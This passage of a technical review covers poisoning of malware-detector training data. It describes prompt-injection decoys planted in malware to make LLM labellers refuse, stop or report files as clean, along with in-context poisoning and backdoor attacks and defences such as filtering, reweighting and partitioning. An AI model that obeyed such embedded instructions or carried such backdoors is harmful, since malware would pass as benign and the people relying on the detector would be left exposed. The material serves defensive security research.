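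The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as full disks, lack of memory and repeated failures. They imitate the format of messages from the software that passes files to a language model, so the model may treat them as real. SentinelLABS believes they are meant to make the model stop, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue, but it reports no test of whether they work.

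Somebody uploaded this program to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later the service's static engines still did not detect it. A dataset builder who relied on antivirus votes would probably have labelled it benign. A language model might have corrected that mistake, which gives malware authors a reason to interfere with the model.

The third case, from August 2026, is a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware. It also includes a comment that contains a request for help making a nuclear weapon but does not affect how the script runs. According to ESET, which discovered the trick and named it GuardBreaker, the comment is meant to trigger a model's safety rules so that the model stops before it reaches the malicious code. ESET does not report testing the trick on any model.

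Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group typically attacks transport and energy organisations, and passes access on to hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET also describes similar tricks in malicious software packages that other companies found. One package contained instructions for models to ignore its malicious code and report it as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can process at once so that it would not analyse the malicious code that followed.

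These cases show that attackers are trying to mislead language models, but the discoverers do not report that any defender's model was fooled. Das and colleagues showed in the laboratory that a model can be. They asked GPT-4 to flag commands hidden in an email, which also contained a note telling anyone looking for instructions to skip the marked passages. GPT-4 returned the email without flagging the commands. This single example does not show how often the trick would work.

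Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, tested whether renaming the labels would help against such attacks. They used 200 film reviews with added instructions to give the wrong answer, "positive" or "negative". When the model has to answer "good" or "bad" instead, or even "cat" or "dog", the added instructions name a label that is no longer in use.

At least one of eight alternative label pairs improved accuracy in seven of the nine model configurations, but the researchers identified the best pairs only after seeing the results. Pairs similar in meaning to the original labels beat the originals on average in only three configurations. Renaming labels is therefore not a dependable fix, and results on security data may differ from those on film reviews.

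### Wrong labels and missing labels

Skynet's message was written to get a false verdict, while macOS.Gaslight and GuardBreaker seem designed to prevent any verdict. A false "benign" label in a training set trains a detector to treat a piece of malware as harmless, whereas a refusal can remove a particular kind of malware from the training data.

Suppose a company collects 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and 40 of those belong to a new family whose files all contain a decoy comment. If the labelling model refuses all 40, the effect depends on what the company does next:

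| Response to a refusal | Effect on the training set |
|---|---|
| Discard the file | The detector gets no examples of the new family, and 40% of the malware is missing |
| Label it benign | The detector gets 40 examples of the family, all with the wrong label |
| Label it malicious | The 40 labels are correct, but anyone could add the comment to a harmless file to get it labelled malicious |
| Send it to an analyst | The labels are probably correct, but an attacker can create extra work by uploading many such files |

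Discarding the files that a model refuses to label can skew the dataset even if every remaining label is correct, because refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly over malicious and harmless files. In the test by Saul and colleagues, Gemini failed to give a verdict on three of the 1,000 files because of rules on prohibited content, and all three were malware. Three files are too few to establish a rate, but malware is more likely than ordinary software to contain material that a model's safety rules forbid.

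Saul and colleagues calculated that counting refusals as "malicious" would have raised the share of malware Gemini caught from 96.2% to 96.8%. That rule worked on files whose authors were not trying to exploit it, but attackers who knew about it could use it for label spoofing without needing a file that antivirus engines recognise.

ESET recommends further checks whenever a model gives no output. A company would also have to notice when the model has processed only part of a file, because the model may then return a confident "benign" verdict that looks like any other label in the training set.

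### Poisoned examples in the prompt

Engineers often include a few solved examples in a labelling model's prompt, the text that contains its instructions. The prompt might show five alerts with their correct labels, followed by a new alert for the model to label. The model can learn the task from these examples, which is called in-context learning.

In-context learning resembles meta-learning, with the examples in the prompt as the support set and the model's earlier training as the outer loop. Unlike MAML's inner loop, it does not change the model's parameters, but some researchers argue that the model's internal calculations have an effect similar to small training steps on the examples.

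Removing poisoned examples from the prompt ends their influence on the model, because the examples do not change its parameters, but it does not correct the labels the model has already produced. If a company uses the same five examples to label a million files, one poisoned example could affect many labels.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, developed an attack called ICLPoison that alters the examples but keeps their labels. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The attacker looks for an alteration δ to an example x that maximises

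> the smallest value of ‖hₗ(x) − hₗ(δ(x))‖ over all layers l,

where hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, scaled to a length of 1. Maximising the smallest change forces every layer to move away from its original state. The attacker can replace up to five words with synonyms, replace up to five characters, or add up to five tokens (words or parts of words) at the end.

The table shows accuracy on film reviews with two possible labels, with five examples in the prompt. The attacker had altered every example the researchers could choose from. For comparison, one column shows accuracy when the examples were unaltered but randomly labelled.

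| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 83.8% | 83.1% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |

He and colleagues had no access to the internals of the two GPT models, so they designed the alterations on Llama2-7B. This probably explains part of the difference, though they also suggest that larger models are harder to attack. All four models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would respond.

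In tests by He and colleagues, random labels in the prompt reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy at sorting short messages by emotion from 73.1% to 43.6%, so the paper's statement that random labels reduced accuracy by less than 7% is not generally true. An attacker who can change the labels in a prompt may therefore do considerable damage without altering the examples.

Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews still fell by more than seven percentage points when only 10% of the available examples were poisoned, and by 15 points when 20% were. If 10% of the available examples are poisoned and a company picks five at random for each prompt, about 41% of its prompts will contain at least one poisoned example. A company that uses one fixed prompt would therefore probably avoid the poisoned examples, but if its prompt did contain one, the poison would affect every label.

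Having GPT-4 rewrite the poisoned examples raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attack added tokens. When the attack used synonyms, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 52.1%, probably because the rewritten text kept much of the altered wording.

A company that checked a few dozen labels would quickly notice an accuracy of 18.5% but could easily miss a backdoor. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ICLAttack, which plants a backdoor through the prompt alone. The researchers added a trigger sentence to some of the film reviews used as "negative" examples and left all the labels correct. The model then tended to label any review "negative" if it contained that sentence.

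Another version used a particular wording of the prompt as the trigger, so the attacker did not have to alter the review. Across three datasets, the attacks succeeded 95.0% of the time on average against the OPT family of models. The second version succeeded every time against a medium-sized OPT model on film reviews, and accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 92.0% to 90.2%.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the examples in the prompt. Someone with that much access to a labelling system might find it simpler to change the stored labels. An outsider could influence the examples only if the system chose them from data that strangers can supply, for instance by looking up earlier files that resemble the new one. The attacker could then upload harmless programs containing a trigger, wait for them to receive correct "benign" labels, and hope that the system uses them as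 examples when the model labels malware containing the same trigger.

Nobody seems to have tested this on security data. A newer study of poisoned prompt examples, *From Theory to Practice* (2025), deals with social media posts about public health.

### A labelling model with a hidden bias

A company may also download a labelling model that somebody has already poisoned. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that uses a language model to decide which alerts deserve attention. A version that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) scores better on a benchmark, so the team switches to it. It dismisses every alert about a user called Alice.

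The researchers built a set of 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, labelled "benign", and fine-tuned two small language models on the combined set. They held back another 100 malicious alerts about Alice for testing.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
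| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

The evidence does not fully support Karlsen and Eilertsen's description of the result as a perfect, reliable backdoor. The clean version of Qwen already missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so poisoning explains only part of the poisoned version's failure. Both poisoned models were also less accurate than the clean ones, and a team with a clean model for comparison could notice the difference.

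The poisoned models may simply have learned to call every alert benign. About 85% of the original alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score about as well as the poisoned models and would also miss all of Alice's malicious alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts about other users, so it's impossible to tell whether the models learned to ignore only the alerts about Alice.

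The experiment still shows that a model can look much better than its original version while missing every malicious alert about one person. If a company used such a model to label training data, a detector trained on those labels could inherit the error and keep it even after the company replaced the model. The researchers did not test whether this happens, and they acknowledge that real alerts are much more varied than their artificial ones.

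An attacker might also poison the web pages and other documents used in a model's original training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. Karlsen and Eilertsen explain that the number needed stayed nearly constant as the models and their clean training data grew.

Most of the malware experiments measure poison as a share of the training set, which makes an attack look harder as the set grows. Many of them poisoned about 1%, whereas 250 documents among ten million are 0.0025%. If the 250-document finding also applied to labelling models, a larger training set would offer little protection. But the finding does not establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model label a particular kind of malware as benign, or that malware detectors can be poisoned with so few files.

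### From a misled model to a damaged detector

Text inside a file can poison a detector only if it makes the labelling model mislabel the file, the company stores that label, and the training set contains enough such labels to make the new detector miss malware it would otherwise have caught. Das and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained a detector on GPT-4's stored labels and separately showed that text in an email could mislead GPT-4, but they did not train a detector on the resulting false labels. A brief search found no experiment that covered the whole process.

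An attacker who wants to poison a detector's training data may need to mislead the labelling model more than occasionally. Suppose the attacker uploads 1,000 malicious files from the same family, and the text inside them misleads the model 10% of the time. The training set then contains 100 of these files labelled "benign" and 900 labelled "malicious", so the detector will probably still learn to recognise the family. An attacker who only wants to get one file past the labelling model needs to mislead it only once.

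The attacker can improve these odds by privately testing different texts on popular models and uploading only files whose text misleads them. They would still have to guess the company's instructions to the model. The company might also combine the model's verdict with antivirus votes, in which case misleading the model alone might not change the label.

The text could also become a trigger. If many malicious files contain the same passage and are labelled "benign", a detector that uses text as a feature may learn to associate the passage with harmless software. For a detector like CommandSans, the passage might be the note that made GPT-4 leave commands unmarked. The small model cannot follow the note's instructions, but if it trained on enough of these emails, it might learn to leave commands unmarked when they appear beside the note. The attacker would then no longer need to mislead a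 language model each time.

Researchers could test this by making two copies of the same set of unlabelled files and adding the text to some of the malware in one copy. The same language model would label both copies, and the researchers would train a detector on each. They could then compare how much new malware, with and without the text, each detector missed. They would also have to separately count the files the model refused to label, because losing examples of malware could make a detector worse even if every stored label were correct.

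## Defences against poisoned training data

A company that suspects its training data is poisoned can try to delete the poisoned examples, use a few trusted examples to reduce the influence of the poisoned ones, or train the model in a way that limits the damage. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on images. In one of the tests on malware detectors, the defence reduced detection far more than the attack did.

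### Comparing each file with its neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check assumes that similar files should have the same label. It compares each training example's label with the majority label among the k most similar examples, and removes the example as mislabelled if the two differ. For instance, it removes an app labelled "malicious" if nine of the app's 11 nearest neighbours are labelled benign. Deep k-NN, a filter from 2020, works this way.

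Lan and colleagues applied Deep k-NN to training data that contained 100 near-copies of TikTok with spoofed labels. The table shows how often the retrained detectors flagged the genuine app, and how much malware they caught, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | TikTok flagged, no filter | k = 3 | k = 11 | Malware caught, no filter | k = 3 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 64.1% |
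| Drebin, boosted trees | 80% | 30% | 0% | 86.8% | 78.4% | 69.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 30% | 60% | 80% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 70% | 0% | 55.5% | 30.1% | 9.2% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 62.6% | 15.2% | 12.7% |

The filter stopped the attack on the MalScan detector, but the detector then missed about 85% of malware. The filter did similar harm when there was no poison to remove. With k at 3, it cut the detector's true positive rate on clean data from 66.8% to 18.5%, so a company that used the filter as a precaution would miss far more malware even if nobody attacked.

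At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter reduced detection by less but gave almost no protection. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time against all five detectors.

Lan and colleagues tested the filter only against 100 copies, which could outvote a copy's other neighbours. The filter may work better against the smallest version of their attack, which uses five copies. Each copy would then have only four others nearby, and with k set to 11, the remaining seven neighbours might outvote them. An attacker could respond by adding more copies.

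When the researchers spoofed the labels of randomly chosen harmless apps, the filter helped the linear model and the neural network but harmed the boosted trees and both random forests, even though scattered wrong labels should be easier to find. They suggest that the filter may have changed the mix of training data in a way that does not suit tree-based models.

### Judging labels with a model that never saw them

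A nearest-neighbour check also depends on how it measures similarity. Many defences compare pictures using the internal features of a network trained on the suspect data. But that network has learned to fit the wrong labels, so it may place a mislabelled picture among pictures of the wrong class.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measured this effect on CIFAR-10 images after FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, had changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels. The audit gave each image a suspicion score equal to the share of its nearest neighbours with a different label. It then computed the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label would score higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

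In an attack that made the classifier label dogs as cats, this chance was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network. It rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without the labels. The poisoned network's design did not cause the low value, since the same network scored 0.995 when trained on correct labels.

Another check worked better still. It averages the DINOv2 features of each class, drops the 20% of pictures furthest from their class average, and recomputes the averages from the rest. It flags a picture as suspicious if the picture is closer to another class's average than to its own. The next table compares this check with SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the poisoned network's features. The last two columns describe a classifier retrained without the suspicious pictures.

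| Attack and defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The check removed the truck attack but left about a quarter of the dog attack. Dogs look more like cats than trucks look like deer, so an attacker can relabel some dogs as cats without making them stand out. By one count, 265 dog pictures could pass as cats, while no truck picture could pass as a deer. An attacker may similarly be able to relabel malware that closely resembles legitimate software.

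A higher detection score did not always mean a safer classifier. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels, scored 0.959 on the dog attack, and the class-average check scored 0.951. But after each method had deleted the same number of pictures, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% of the time with the class-average check. The score depends on how a method ranks all 50,000 pictures, but a defender deletes only the few thousand at the top of the ranking.

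The audit also tested an attacker who knew about the checks and chose label changes that would not look suspicious. The class-average check found only 1.4% of the changes designed to evade it, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5% of them. When the defender deleted 5% of the data, the attack's success rate fell by only four or five percentage points, to between 14% and 24% depending on which check each side used.

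However, the same dog attack succeeded 94.7% of the time when the attacker did not try to hide. Avoiding the checks therefore weakened the attack much more than the deletions did. A stronger attacker might design the labels with the checks in mind from the start, which this one did not do.

A version of the method for malware would need a model that represents programs well but was not trained on the suspect labels. DINOv2 had an advantage on CIFAR-10 because its training images resembled those in that dataset. According to the audit, the method may fail on unfamiliar kinds of data.

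DIVA (2023) trains a meta-learner to recognise poisoned datasets instead of individual poisoned examples. An alarm about a whole dataset could prompt a company to investigate a data feed, but it would not show which files to delete.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) defines poisoning mathematically and proves that any effective attack under that definition can be detected effectively. Its test runs in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof covers only attacks that fit the definition, and it does not show that the filters described above would detect those attacks.

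### Learning how much each example should count

A company can give suspect files less weight in training instead of deleting them. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this using a small set of examples whose labels are known to be correct. Like MAML, the method has an inner and an outer step, but its outer step adjusts the weights of training examples instead of the model's starting point.

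For each round of training, the program does the following:

1. It takes a batch of ordinary examples and a batch of trusted ones.
2. It sets up a trial training step in which each ordinary example has an adjustable weight, starting at zero.
3. It calculates whether slightly raising each weight would reduce the model's error on the trusted batch.
4. It gives helpful examples a weight in proportion to how much they help, gives harmful ones zero, and scales the weights to add up to 1.
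5. It discards the trial step and takes a real one with the new weights.

The result of the third and fourth steps, before scaling, is

> wᵢ ∝ max(0, g · gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the gradient of the error on example i, and g is the average gradient on the trusted batch. The product is positive when both would move the model in a similar direction.

Suppose a detector has one parameter and g is 2. Three training files have gradients of 3, 1 and −4, so their products with g are 6, 2 and −8. Setting the negative product to zero and scaling the others to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third file has no effect on the detector's update.

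Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy. Weighting the training examples raised accuracy to 86.9% when the weights were learned using 1,000 trusted images, but random weights reached 86.1% without any trusted images. The researchers think random weights help by making it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels.

The trusted pictures mattered more when all the wrong labels named the same class. With ten trusted pictures per class, learned weights reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for random weights. A simpler method, which stops ordinary training early and then trains briefly on the trusted pictures, reached 85.2%. Learned weights had a larger advantage over this method on CIFAR-100, at 59.3% to 55.2%. Training with learned weights takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

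These experiments used random errors, not errors chosen by an attacker. A correctly labelled benign program that contains a trigger may move the model in much the same direction as trusted benign programs do, and so receive a high weight. Concept drift could cause the opposite problem if the trusted files are old, because correctly labelled malware from a new family may then appear to make the model worse and receive no weight.

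### The trusted set as a target

A company that relies on a trusted set gives attackers a reason to poison that set. In the one-parameter example, if mislabelled files in the trusted set changed g from 2 to −2, the products would become −6, −2 and 8. The two good files would then get no weight, and the detector would learn only from the third file, which it had ignored before.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much poison five image defences could tolerate in a trusted set. The table gives each defence's result with a clean trusted set and with a poisoned one.

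| Defence and measure | Poisoned pictures | Clean set | Poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned pictures found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD: score for recognising backdoored models (guessing scores 50) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9 | 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
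| MW-Net: accuracy after training on wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

A single poisoned picture made the frequency detector useless. If a company picked 100 files at random as its trusted set, and 1% of its files were poisoned, there would be a 63% chance that the set included at least one poisoned file.

MW-Net, which also learns weights for training examples, performed better. It beat the 70.0% accuracy of training without a defence even though a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong, the same share as in the rest of the data. Those labels were wrong at random, so the result does not show how well MW-Net would withstand an attacker who chose which labels to change.

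### Finding a trusted set in poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for people who have no trusted set. It assumes that a model trained on clean examples will make large errors on poisoned ones, because their content or labels differ from those of clean data. Meta-Sift therefore looks for weights that separate the two groups:

> choose v to maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ\*, zᵢ),
>
> where θ\* is the θ that minimises Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ).

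Here L is the error on example zᵢ, and vᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is higher for examples more likely to be clean. The lower line describes training a model mainly on examples with high weights. The upper line favours low weights for the examples that this model gets wrong. The problem has the same nested form as the attacker's, except that the defender makes the outer choice.

Finding an exact solution would take too long, so Meta-Sift approximates one. It trains a classifier on all the data for one pass. During a second pass, a small network learns to weight the pictures based on the classifier's errors. Meta-Sift repeats this several times, randomly cropping, rotating, flipping and blurring the pictures, and averages the weights. It then keeps the highest-weighted pictures in each class.

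Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to choose 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures under each of 12 attacks, and it never chose a poisoned one. Five older filters avoided poisoned pictures entirely in only one of 60 combinations of filter and attack, and often did worse than random selection. In one test, the frequency detector found 88.5% of the poison when it used pictures chosen by Meta-Sift, compared with 89.3% when it used a set known to be clean and 44.9% when it used a random selection.

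Zeng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and had access to all the data. The attacker altered the poisoned pictures in two ways to raise their weights, but the 1,000 selected pictures were still all clean. They leave open whether a better attack could succeed.

Meta-Sift assumes that most examples in each class are clean. This is doubtful for malware families with few files, because an attacker could easily supply most of them. A new family can also look like poison, because a model trained on other malware may misclassify it. The method might then keep only familiar files.

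Meta-Sift also reliably selects only about 5% of the data, which is too little to train an accurate model, so a company would still need another defence to clean the rest.

### Limiting how many votes a file can change

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the effect of poisoned examples without trying to identify them. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule called a hash function turns each training file into a number, which assigns the file to one of k parts.
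2. The program trains a separate model on each part.
3. The models vote on every new file.

The hash function considers only the file itself, so adding one file never moves another to a different part. Each added file can therefore change only one model and one vote. If the winning label has n votes and the runner-up has m, the verdict survives any

> ρ = ⌊(n − m − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the winning label would also win a tie and 1 if it would not.

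Suppose a company splits 32,900 apps, about the size of the training set in Lan and colleagues' experiments, into 250 parts of roughly 132 apps and trains one model on each. For the TikTok app, 160 models vote "benign" and 90 vote "malicious". If 35 benign votes changed, the models would tie at 125 each. The verdict stays correct with up to 35 poisoned files if ties count as benign, and up to 34 if they count as malicious.

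That would be enough to stop the attack with five copies of TikTok, but far from enough to guarantee protection against an availability attack that poisons 1% of the training set, or 329 files. The larger attack could still fail. If the hash function spread the 329 poisoned files at random, they would reach about 183 of the 250 parts, but one or two bad files among the 132 in a part may not change that model's vote.

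The number of poisoned files the company is protected against also depends on how it builds its dataset. Changing the label of an existing file counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another. Replacing a clean file with a poisoned one in a dataset of fixed size also counts as two. In either case, a limit of 34 changes would protect the company against only 17 poisoned files.

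The guarantee applies to one verdict at a time, and that verdict can still be wrong. A verdict decided by 130 votes to 120 would be protected against only four or five added files. Malware that resembles harmless software may often produce such close votes.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), the method also protects against backdoors if the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning. Malware triggers may not meet this condition, because the largest triggers in the drift-detector experiments worked even without poisoning.

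### Why more parts can mean less protection

The verdict can never be guaranteed against more than k/2 changes, so a high limit requires many parts. But with more parts, each part is smaller and the models are less accurate. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on pictures. The last column is the number of additions or removals at which half of the test pictures still had a guaranteed correct verdict.

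| Pictures | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

A model can learn handwritten digits from a few dozen examples, but it needs more to learn CIFAR-10 pictures. When the CIFAR-10 training set was split into 250 parts, each model had only 200 pictures to learn from, and the models' combined vote was right little more than half the time. These weaker models also disagreed more, so the guarantee against poisoning shrank even though more models were voting.

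Wang and Feizi estimate how many parts a dataset can be split into by dividing its size by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a good malware detector needs ten million programs, the low end of Severi's estimate, a company with 100 million could split them into at most ten parts, and even a unanimous vote would withstand only five changes.

Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each can be smaller. In Wang and Feizi's test on 1.28 million small photographs, training 16 small networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. But in the faster of two settings, the small networks took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, compared with 14 seconds for the large one. That delay could matter for security products that have little time to check a file.

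*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if their models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, larger gains would have to come from models that need less data.

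Wang and Feizi also describe a version that splits the data by collection date, which seems well suited to malware feeds. It guarantees protection against attacks that start too late or are too brief to affect most of the models. However, concept drift would make the models trained on older data less useful, and those are the models that a recent attack could not have poisoned.

### Guarantees against changed labels

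A company can get a stronger guarantee if it assumes that an attacker can change only the labels on its files. Levine and Feizi describe an earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues that uses randomised smoothing. In principle, the method trains many models, each on a copy of the data in which every label has been flipped with a fixed probability, and takes their consensus. An attacker's few extra flips make little difference among so many random ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the consensus without training all the models.

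Levine and Feizi adapted their method to the same problem. Each model learns general features from all the pictures but is trained on labels from only its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, half of the test pictures were still guaranteed to be classified correctly after 392 labels were changed, compared with 175 for randomised smoothing. With the data split into 1,000 parts, accuracy was 89.0%, whereas the version that does not assume the pictures are unaltered reached 44.5%.

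A limit of 392 changed labels is higher than the 300 with which FLIP reached a 95% success rate using corner patches, but well below the 1,000 it needed to reach 99% using the wave pattern. The comparison is only approximate, because Levine and Feizi measured the limit on ordinary pictures, and the vote on a picture with a trigger may be closer.

The stronger guarantee does not cover label spoofing, because the attacker both supplies the file and causes it to be mislabelled. All the models would learn features from that file, so it could affect more than one vote.

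### When one file changes many labels

Automatic labelling can weaken partition guarantees, because they count every changed training example. Suppose one poisoned file from the previous training round makes a detector mislabel 200 of the 10,000 new files it labels for the next round. If the poisoned file is still in the training set, the new set differs from the clean one by 401 changes, one for that file and two for each wrong label. A guarantee that covers up to 34 changes would not apply, even though the attacker supplied only one file.

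A language model that labels files can cause the same problem if a single poisoned example in its prompt affects many labels. Antivirus votes are safer in this respect, as long as each uploaded file affects only its own label. But if antivirus companies copy a false detection and apply it to similar files, one upload can affect many labels.

For pseudo-labels, a company could restore the limit by also keeping the parts separate during labelling. Each model would label only the new files that belong to its own part, so its mistakes would never reach the other models. The labels would probably be less accurate because each model would have learned from so little data, and this could make self-poisoning worse.

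### Matching the defence to the attack

The next table compares the defences by type of attack. Most of the evidence comes from images, and the entries on partitioning apply only when the vote is clear and the number of changes to the training data is limited.

| Attack | Deleting suspect examples | Using a trusted set | Partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered wrong labels | Helped two of five Android detectors | Learned weights greatly improved accuracy on images | Protects up to the limit, which 1% poisoning can easily exceed |
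| Near-copies of one harmless app | Deep k-NN failed or cost too much detection | No result in these studies | Could stop an attack with five copies |
| Backdoor with correct labels | A label check has nothing to correct | Meta-Sift found clean pictures to support other defences | Protects up to the limit if the trigger is harmless without poisoning |
| Backdoor through labels alone | Removed one image attack and weakened three | No result in these studies | Protects against a few hundred changes if the files are trustworthy |

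Companies can combine these methods, but each added step can create a new weakness. For example, applying a nearest-neighbour filter before partitioning could weaken the guarantee that partitioning provides, because one poisoned file might make the filter delete several clean ones, and each deletion would count as another change to the training data. Applying the filter separately within each part would avoid this, but the filter would have fewer neighbours to compare.

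Attackers can also adapt to filters and trusted sets once they know how these work. In the 2026 FLIP audit, the check that had performed best against attackers unaware of it missed nearly all the label changes designed to evade it. The same year, Utomo and colleagues found that poisoned files with ordinary feature values mostly escaped a malware filter. Meta-Sift withstood the adaptive attacks in its own tests, but those tests covered only images and a few ways of altering them. Partitioning's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the hash function and all the training data, because the proof covers every possible attack within the limit.

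## Labelling cost and label integrity

Filters and partitioning limit the damage that wrong labels do once they are in the training data. A company can also try to get more labels right to begin with by waiting for antivirus verdicts to settle, comparing independent sources or paying experts to check files. Each of these uses some of the time or money that automatic labelling saved.

### What automatic labels save

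In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) worked with 1.1 million Windows programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. A 40-core cluster extracted the features, trained the models and classified the programs in ten hours. Most of the labels came from antivirus scans that VirusTotal had already run. At ten minutes per program, experts would have needed about 183,000 hours to label all the programs.

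Automatic labels also arrive early, when labels are most useful, but the first antivirus verdicts on new malware are often wrong. Miller and colleagues retrained their detector every week and tested it on the following week's programs. With only the labels available at the time, it caught 76% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 80% when the researchers revealed each program's correct label four weeks after the program first appeared, and 84% when they revealed it after one week. With correct labels from the first day, it would have caught 92%.

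### Waiting for verdicts to settle

Miller and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the security company Damballa, which found that 66% of malware was detected within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. In their own data, 29.6% of the programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost five or more.

Waiting therefore mostly corrects the labels of malware that the engines first marked as benign, and rarely clears a file that many engines have flagged. It would probably not help much against label spoofing, because nothing obvious would make the engines stop detecting the embedded file.

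*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) reports that the gain from waiting becomes insignificant after 30 days, the minimum wait for benign files in *EMBER2024*. It puts the best number of scanners at three to seven.

Zhu and colleagues found much less stability in the verdicts of individual engines. After 50 days, only 9% of files had verdicts that no engine changed again before the study ended, more than ten months later. Without the 15 engines that changed their verdicts most, 43% of files had fixed verdicts from the first day. With only the five most stable engines, the share was 88% on the first day and 95% by day 77. But one of those five engines labelled every file benign, so stable verdicts are not good evidence that an engine is accurate.

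The two findings are compatible, because a file can keep the same overall label while individual engines change their verdicts. More than half of the changes that Zhu and colleagues recorded were glitches that soon reversed, usually the next day. A dataset builder can spot these with little effort by scanning a file on three consecutive days. Of the 115 papers in their survey, 104 relied on a single scan, while in a few others the researchers waited between ten days and more than two years.

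Waiting for labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If researchers train it on labels collected months later, it uses information that nobody had at the time. In tests by Miller and colleagues, this raised the measured detection rate from 72% to 91% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

### Ten or eighty expert reviews a day

A few expert reviews can replace some of the waiting. Miller and colleagues labelled a program malicious if antivirus engines agreed that it was, or if the researchers' own detector gave it a very high score. They sent the highest-scoring of the remaining programs to a reviewer and labelled the rest benign. They chose high scores because these programs would otherwise be labelled benign, so a review changes a label only if it finds malware.

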